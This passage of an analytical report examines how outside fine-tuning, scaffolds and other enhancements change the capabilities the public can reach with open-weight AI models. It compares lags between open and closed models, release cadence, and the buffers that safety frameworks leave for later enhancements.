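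The right size for a buffer also depends on how long it has to last. Suppose new enhancements add one point a month. A developer that re-tests its closed model every four months needs a buffer of 4 points, because it can add safeguards or withdraw the model after each test. If people use an open-weight model for three years, its developer needs 36 points at release, unless the gains level off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to test more often, or change its alert threshold, if progress is faster than its buffer allows. Neither change would help with a model whose weights were already public. The paper gives the developer only 25% for explaining how it accounts for later enhancements, with questions about which ones it used and what forecasts it made. It adds that the issue is more serious with reasoning models, since users can often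 improve them just by using more compute at inference.

OpenAI's choice to train GPT-OSS with its best private methods gave it some buffer, because an attacker in 2025 probably had worse methods and public ones would take time to catch up. How much time is unclear. A smaller developer whose methods are no better than the public's gets no such buffer.

Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They say developers should judge it by what a well-resourced outsider could get from it through fine-tuning. They don't specify how much lower the threshold should be, but recommend an overall judgement that includes how well a society could withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another. They acknowledge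 that if a model turns out to be too dangerous after release, the only remaining response is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

Developers can learn more before publishing the weights by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines suggests adding a stage where outsiders fine-tune a model on the company's servers, which would show how much they can add while the company can still cut off access. Staging helps only with techniques that people find before the weights are published. Thinking Machines also wants the stages to move quickly so that what defenders learn stays relevant.

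## Does a release keep raising the public floor?

Outsiders can improve released models by every route described so far, but an improvement raises the public capability floor only if people can get it and nothing better is already available for the same money. The table below compares the main cases, including whether each one changes the best public score, the cost of a given score or the number of people who can reach that score.

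In its last row the original developer did the work, which gives an idea of how much room a 2026 release has left. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had trained Kimi K3 further with large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology news site. The new model has as many parameters as K3, though Moonshot swapped some attention layers for a cheaper kind. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 11 points more than K3, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Russian-language report. (K3's 57.1 at release came from an earlier version of the index.)

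| Case | Change | Gain | Cost | How general | Public? | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, rewritten scaffolds | Scaffold | 31.4% to 80.2% on routine tasks | $60 per task, plus about 100 checked examples | One scaffold per task | Method | Cost of a given score |
| DeepSeek-R1 at 2 bits | Quantization | None (82.6, against 83.5 as published) | Little compute | Broad, on short questions | Yes | Number of people who can run it |
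| s1, from Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning | 26.7% to 56.7% on AIME | About $20, without the data | Maths, some science | Yes, with data and code | Score on one graphics card |
| Sakana's merge of Mistral-7B fine-tunes | Merging | 52.0% on Japanese maths, against 30.0% for the best parent | About $4.5\times10^{18}$ FLOP | Japanese and maths | Yes | Score on one graphics card |
| Security agent on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Retries, instructions, fine-tuning | Over 40% more puzzles solved | Under $36 | Tasks that allow retries | Method | Score at a small budget |
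| Tenet, from Kimi K3 | Reinforcement learning | At most 6.5 points on corporate law, from training alone | Over $500,000 | Legal work | No | Nothing |
| Composer 2.5, from Kimi K2.5 | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 47.3 to 69.3 on Terminal-Bench | 5.7 times the base model's compute | Coding | No | Nothing |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Kimi K3 | The developer's own reinforcement learning | 44 to 55 on the index | Substantially more training compute | Broad | Yes | Best open score |

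None of the models that outside developers released was the best open-weight model of its day. They changed what someone can do with one graphics card or a few dollars, but they had competition there too. In the same month as s1, DeepSeek published its own 32-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen2.5, which scored 72.6% on the AIME. The two outside developers with the largest budgets did not release their weights.

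### Three expectations

Some people expect the floor to rise a long way, because nobody can recall the weights and every later method adds to what people can do with them. Davidson and colleagues come close to this view in advising developers to leave a safety margin for future enhancements. The Centre for Future Generations likewise sees distinct governance challenges in weights that anyone can modify and fine-tune. There is a good case for this view, since Qwen2.5-32B more than doubled its AIME score four months after release, using a technique its developer had not applied.

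Post-training is also starting to need less human labour. In IT之家's table, K3.1 Pro scored 36.5 on version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent post-trains other models, while the best closed model scored 44.6. People who can't fine-tune a model themselves can now download one that has some of the skill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes with approval that at least one developer's safety framework lists automated AI research among the factors that could increase later enhancements.

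The opposite expectation is that outsiders will add little, because developers now do most of the post-training before release. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An outsider whose fine-tune used 1% of the base model's compute, as was typical in the 2023 survey, was therefore matching the developer's post-training compute. Then reasoning methods made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months, which can't last because post-training would match pretraining in well under a year. An outsider who uses 1% today adds only a little to the developer's post-training. The best evidence for this view is Wallace and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's own staff,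 with a budget in the millions, could barely improve GPT-OSS on security puzzles.

Outside developers may also add a good deal to a model, only for their work to soon stop mattering because the next open release does the same things better. Longpre and colleagues assumed as much when they counted downloads as a sign of real interest only in a model's first year. On this view, improvements to an old model work, but they don't change what the public can do once people move to a newer one.

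### Turning a gain into months

The three expectations differ mainly about time, so it helps to express gains in months. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how much better algorithms have made each operation. Suppose it grows by a factor $g$ each year at the leading developers. After $t$ years it has grown by $g^t$. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of $G$ is then worth the time it takes for $g^t$ to reach $G$:

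$$\text{months} = 12\,\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}.$$

Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. A common estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Multiplying the two gives $g = 15$, so a 5-fold gain equals about 7 months of progress and a 20-fold gain about 13 months.

The answer depends on $g$, and the evidence allows a wide range:

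| Yearly growth $g$ | Assumption | $G=5$ | $G=10$ | $G=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Compute of the best models grows slowly; algorithms improve 3 times | 12 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 15 | Compute grows 5 times; algorithms improve 3 times | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 30 | Compute and algorithms together 10 times; post-training another 3 times | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |

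The low value comes from the same Epoch AI article. The largest training runs didn't always produce the best models, and most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.6 times a year, or just under 5 times with better algorithms included. The high value comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which combines growth of over 10 times a year from pretraining with Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training adds another factor of 3.

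The high value is the fairest for comparing an enhanced old model with a new release, because the new one already includes its developer's latest post-training. Qwen2.5-32B gives a rough check. Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from reasoning training was 10, worth 8 months at $g=30$ and 10 months at $g=15$. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B seven months after Qwen2.5-32B, and it scored 67% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, while s1 had reached 59.6%. The new model was therefore ahead slightly sooner than either calculation suggests. This check covers only one model on one benchmark, and s1 probably captured only part of what reasoning training can add.

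The formula also shows why gains from 2020 to 2023 are a poor guide to current models. At $g=15$, chain of thought's gain of about 9 on PaLM was worth about 10 months, but its usual gain of 1.2 to 2 on newer Anthropic models was worth one to three. Toolformer's gain of 20 would be worth 13 months, but developers now train models to call tools before releasing them. Teaching a model something it can already do has a gain of 1, which is worth zero months.

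Nobody has measured the same set of enhancements on a current open-weight model, so their effect in 2026 is unknown. Indirect evidence suggests a gain of a few months from cheap methods on a model that its developer has post-trained well, and a larger gain from methods the developer did not have.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models limits how much an enhancement has to achieve for the public to match the best systems. Epoch AI estimated this lag using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model's score had to exceed the closed model's rather than be close enough that chance could explain the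 difference.

The gap in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months, so the stricter six-month figure seems the better one to remember.

Others arrive at different numbers:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
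| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Cybersecurity; photographs of furniture assembly | 6 to 7 months; about 7 |
| yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model with the same index score | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public and 8 private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The last of these makes the most serious criticism. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing so. This gap was nearly twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are not public, and it has grown since January 2025. The likely reason is that developers of open models train towards public tests, or fail to keep test questions out of their training data. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low for the same reason, and adds that closed developers don't always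 release their best models.

The article lists faults in the private benchmarks too. Testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the score. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the eight benchmarks. Both faults would make the gap look longer than it is, so 8 to 10 months is probably towards the upper end.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis are more optimistic. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they divide recent history into three eras and time how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. An update of DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and an open model took six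 months to pass it. If the latest era started with GPT-5.2, the time would have fallen by about 30% instead of half. They also report that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but their own staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work.

These lags let us test whether outsiders add a great deal. At $g=15$, a four-month lag corresponds to a gain of about 2.5, a six-month lag to about 4 and a ten-month lag to nearly 10. If outsiders could routinely add a gain of 5 to the best open-weight model, and the lag were four to six months, the public would already have derivatives as good as the best closed models. But the recent leaders among open-weight models all came from their original developers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 as successive leaders before K3. Few people pay to test a volunteer's derivative on such an index,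 so a good one could go unnoticed, though probably not one that matched the best closed models on all kinds of tasks.

### How fast open releases replace one another

Moonshot published the weights of K2.5 on 27 January 2026, K2.6 on 20 April, K3 on 27 July and K3.1 Pro on 5 November. These releases were 83, 98 and 101 days apart, so an outsider who started work on one of the first three when it came out had about three months before Moonshot published a better model. Other developers shortened that window further. GLM-5.2 took the lead in June, and three days after K3's launch Alibaba announced an early version of Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model whose weights it promised to release.

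K3 kept its lead for less than three months. According to kv.by, K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one from 12 points to 3. The leading closed model had 58 points, so the previous best open-weight model must have had about 46, compared with K3's 44.

Each new release has been worth months of progress. K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, up from 148.2 for K2.5. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so the gain equals about three months, roughly the time between the two releases. Moonshot alone therefore seems to have moved about as fast as the frontier, though the margins of error overlap and the size of the gain is uncertain. An outside enhancement to K2.5 worth seven months would have needed to be ready soon after K2.5's release to stay ahead of Moonshot's own models for long.

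But some replacements were built on earlier models. Moonshot trained K2 further to make K2.5, and K3 further to make K3.1 Pro. The version of K2 published in September 2025 scored 141.2 on Epoch AI's index. Less than five months later, K2.5 scored 148.2, with an estimated 1.9 times the training compute. The seven-point rise equals half a year of progress at the frontier.

K3.1 Pro suggests that developers' own post-training can leave substantial room for improvement. Moonshot had already put K3 through an elaborate post-training process, yet three months later K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher on the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, kv.by reports a rise from 13% to 65.7%. K3.1 Pro also did better in Agent Arena, which uses signals from real sessions, such as complaints and failed commands, to estimate how far each model improves on the average one. IT之家 reports 0.9%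 for K3 and 5.1% for K3.1 Pro. That put K3.1 Pro 13th among all models, lower than its index score would suggest.

K3's weights still had plenty of unused potential at release, but reaching it took a developer with Moonshot's data, practice environments and hardware. Harvey used a tiny fraction of those resources on Tenet and got a modest gain in one field. The claim that developers have already done the post-training is therefore right about what small groups can add, but it doesn't mean that the models have reached their limit.

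### Enhanced models against their successors

If outside work kept old releases competitive, at least one enhanced model should match or beat the next release from the same family. The table compares five enhanced models with their successors. In most of these comparisons, the scores come from different testers, different scaffolds or both.

| Enhanced model | Benchmark | Its score | Successor | Successor's score | When the successor came |
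|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | Qwen3-32B | 67% | 3 months later |
| DeepSWE-Preview | SWE-bench Verified | 42.2% | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 49.4% | 7 months later |
| Composer 2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | About a month later |
| Composer 2.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | Kimi K2.6 | 66.7% | Before it |
| Tenet | Harvey's legal benchmark | 19.7% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23.7% | About two months later |

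Only Composer 2.5 came out ahead. The K2.6 scores come from *Composer 2.5 vs Kimi K2.6* on the comparison site LLM Reference, which also lists SWE-bench Multilingual scores of 79.8 for Composer 2.5 and 76.7 for K2.6. According to the site, the two models ran in different scaffolds. K2.5 lost 8 points on that benchmark when it moved into Cursor's scaffold, so the difference in scaffolds could explain leads of about 3 points. The safest conclusion is that Composer 2.5 matched K2.6 at coding.

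An enhanced older model has therefore matched its successor at least once, but under conditions that few developers can meet. Cursor used several times the compute that went into K2.5 and worked on a single skill that it could test thoroughly. It did not release the resulting model to the public. Its earlier attempt, Composer 2, fell behind K2.6 within about a month. Cursor's decision to train its next model from scratch suggests that it no longer expects to gain as much by building on K2.5.

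DeepSWE-Preview scored 59% with test-time scaling, which uses more compute for each problem, so it could beat the later Qwen model. But people can also use test-time scaling on the newer model, and a fair comparison would apply it to both. The same is true of most enhancements that work at inference, including scaffolds.

The comparison between Tenet and K3.1 Pro is the weakest. Moonshot reports 23.7% for K3.1 Pro, below the 26.7% that the older K3 scored in Artificial Analysis's set-up, so the results depend more on the set-up than on the model. Tenet may still be better at the work Harvey's customers do.

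### One release or the methods that everyone shares

A better scaffold or training method usually works on many models, so the rise in public capability after a release is not all due to that release. For a fixed task and budget, let $F_t(M)$ be the floor at time $t$ when $M$ is the set of published models. The contribution of one model $m$ is the difference that its publication makes:

$$\Delta_t(m) = F_t(M) - F_t(M\setminus\{m\}).$$

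Suppose model A scores 50 and the best alternative scores 45. Publishing A raises the floor by 5 points. Six months later, someone publishes a method that adds 8 points to either model. The floor rises to 58, but without A it would have risen to 53, so A still contributes 5 points and the method contributes 8. Then another developer releases a model that scores 60. A's contribution falls to zero, even though A is now 8 points better than at release.

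A model can thus keep improving while its release matters less over time. Much of the disagreement about open weights mixes up these two facts. People who stress that nobody can recall the weights are thinking of the model's own score, which can only rise as methods improve, while those who expect the next release to overtake it are thinking of how much the release adds to what the public can do.

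How much K3.1 Pro adds to public security capability depends on which model people would otherwise use. Moonshot published the weights of a version trained without cybersecurity data. On the company's own test, which uses newly discovered flaws in widely used software, kv.by reports that this version solved 81.0% of the tasks, the unrestricted version 90.5% and K3 33.3%. If K3 is the alternative, the release raises public capability on this test by 48 points. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro does not raise the public's best score.

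A release's contribution can also grow after publication in two ways. Some methods suit one model better than its rivals, such as the scaffolds that Yang and colleagues tuned to a single model's faults. Other developers can also learn from the model. For example, developers trained s1.1, Bespoke-32B and other small models on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so users of those models benefited from R1 without running it. To count this benefit properly, $F_t(M\setminus\{m\})$ would have to leave out everything that others learned from $m$, which nobody can trace in full.

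Zhang and colleagues offer the best evidence on how far shared methods improve models in general. For each level of pretraining compute, they set a limit that 98% of post-trained models fall below, then checked whether the next period's models also stayed below it. Models up to early 2025 did so on four of six benchmarks, to within 2 percentage points. On these four, which mostly test knowledge and general reasoning, better post-training had not moved the limit for a given amount of pretraining. The limit kept rising on hard maths. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on a knowledge test but far below it on maths and on following instructions.

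This fits the s1 results, where long reasoning raised maths scores much more than science scores. It also suggests that new methods can improve how a 2024 model works through a problem, but are unlikely to add much of the knowledge that a bigger or more recent pretraining run would have given it. The data end before most of the large-scale reinforcement learning of 2025 and 2026, so the four stable limits may have moved since then.

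Methods also spread without the weights. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out what it did and copy it, and distillation speeds up the copying. DeepSeek's efficient mixture-of-experts designs became a common research subject for other developers, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026), though a Chinese state newspaper has reason to stress this. The Decoder reports that when Moonshot released K3, it also published fast attention code, a communication library for mixture-of-experts models and tools for running agents at scale. K3 lost its lead within three months, but other developers can still use the code for their own models.

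Some releases keep contributing because nothing replaces them for a particular group of users. AI Singapore and Alibaba built Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 from Alibaba's Qwen for the languages of Southeast Asia, which a stronger general model may handle badly. K3 can't replace a 27-billion-parameter model for someone with one graphics card, regardless of their scores. One programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models?* pays for Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chooses the much weaker Qwen3.6 27B, because it does the boring work but needs enough supervision that he still understands his code.
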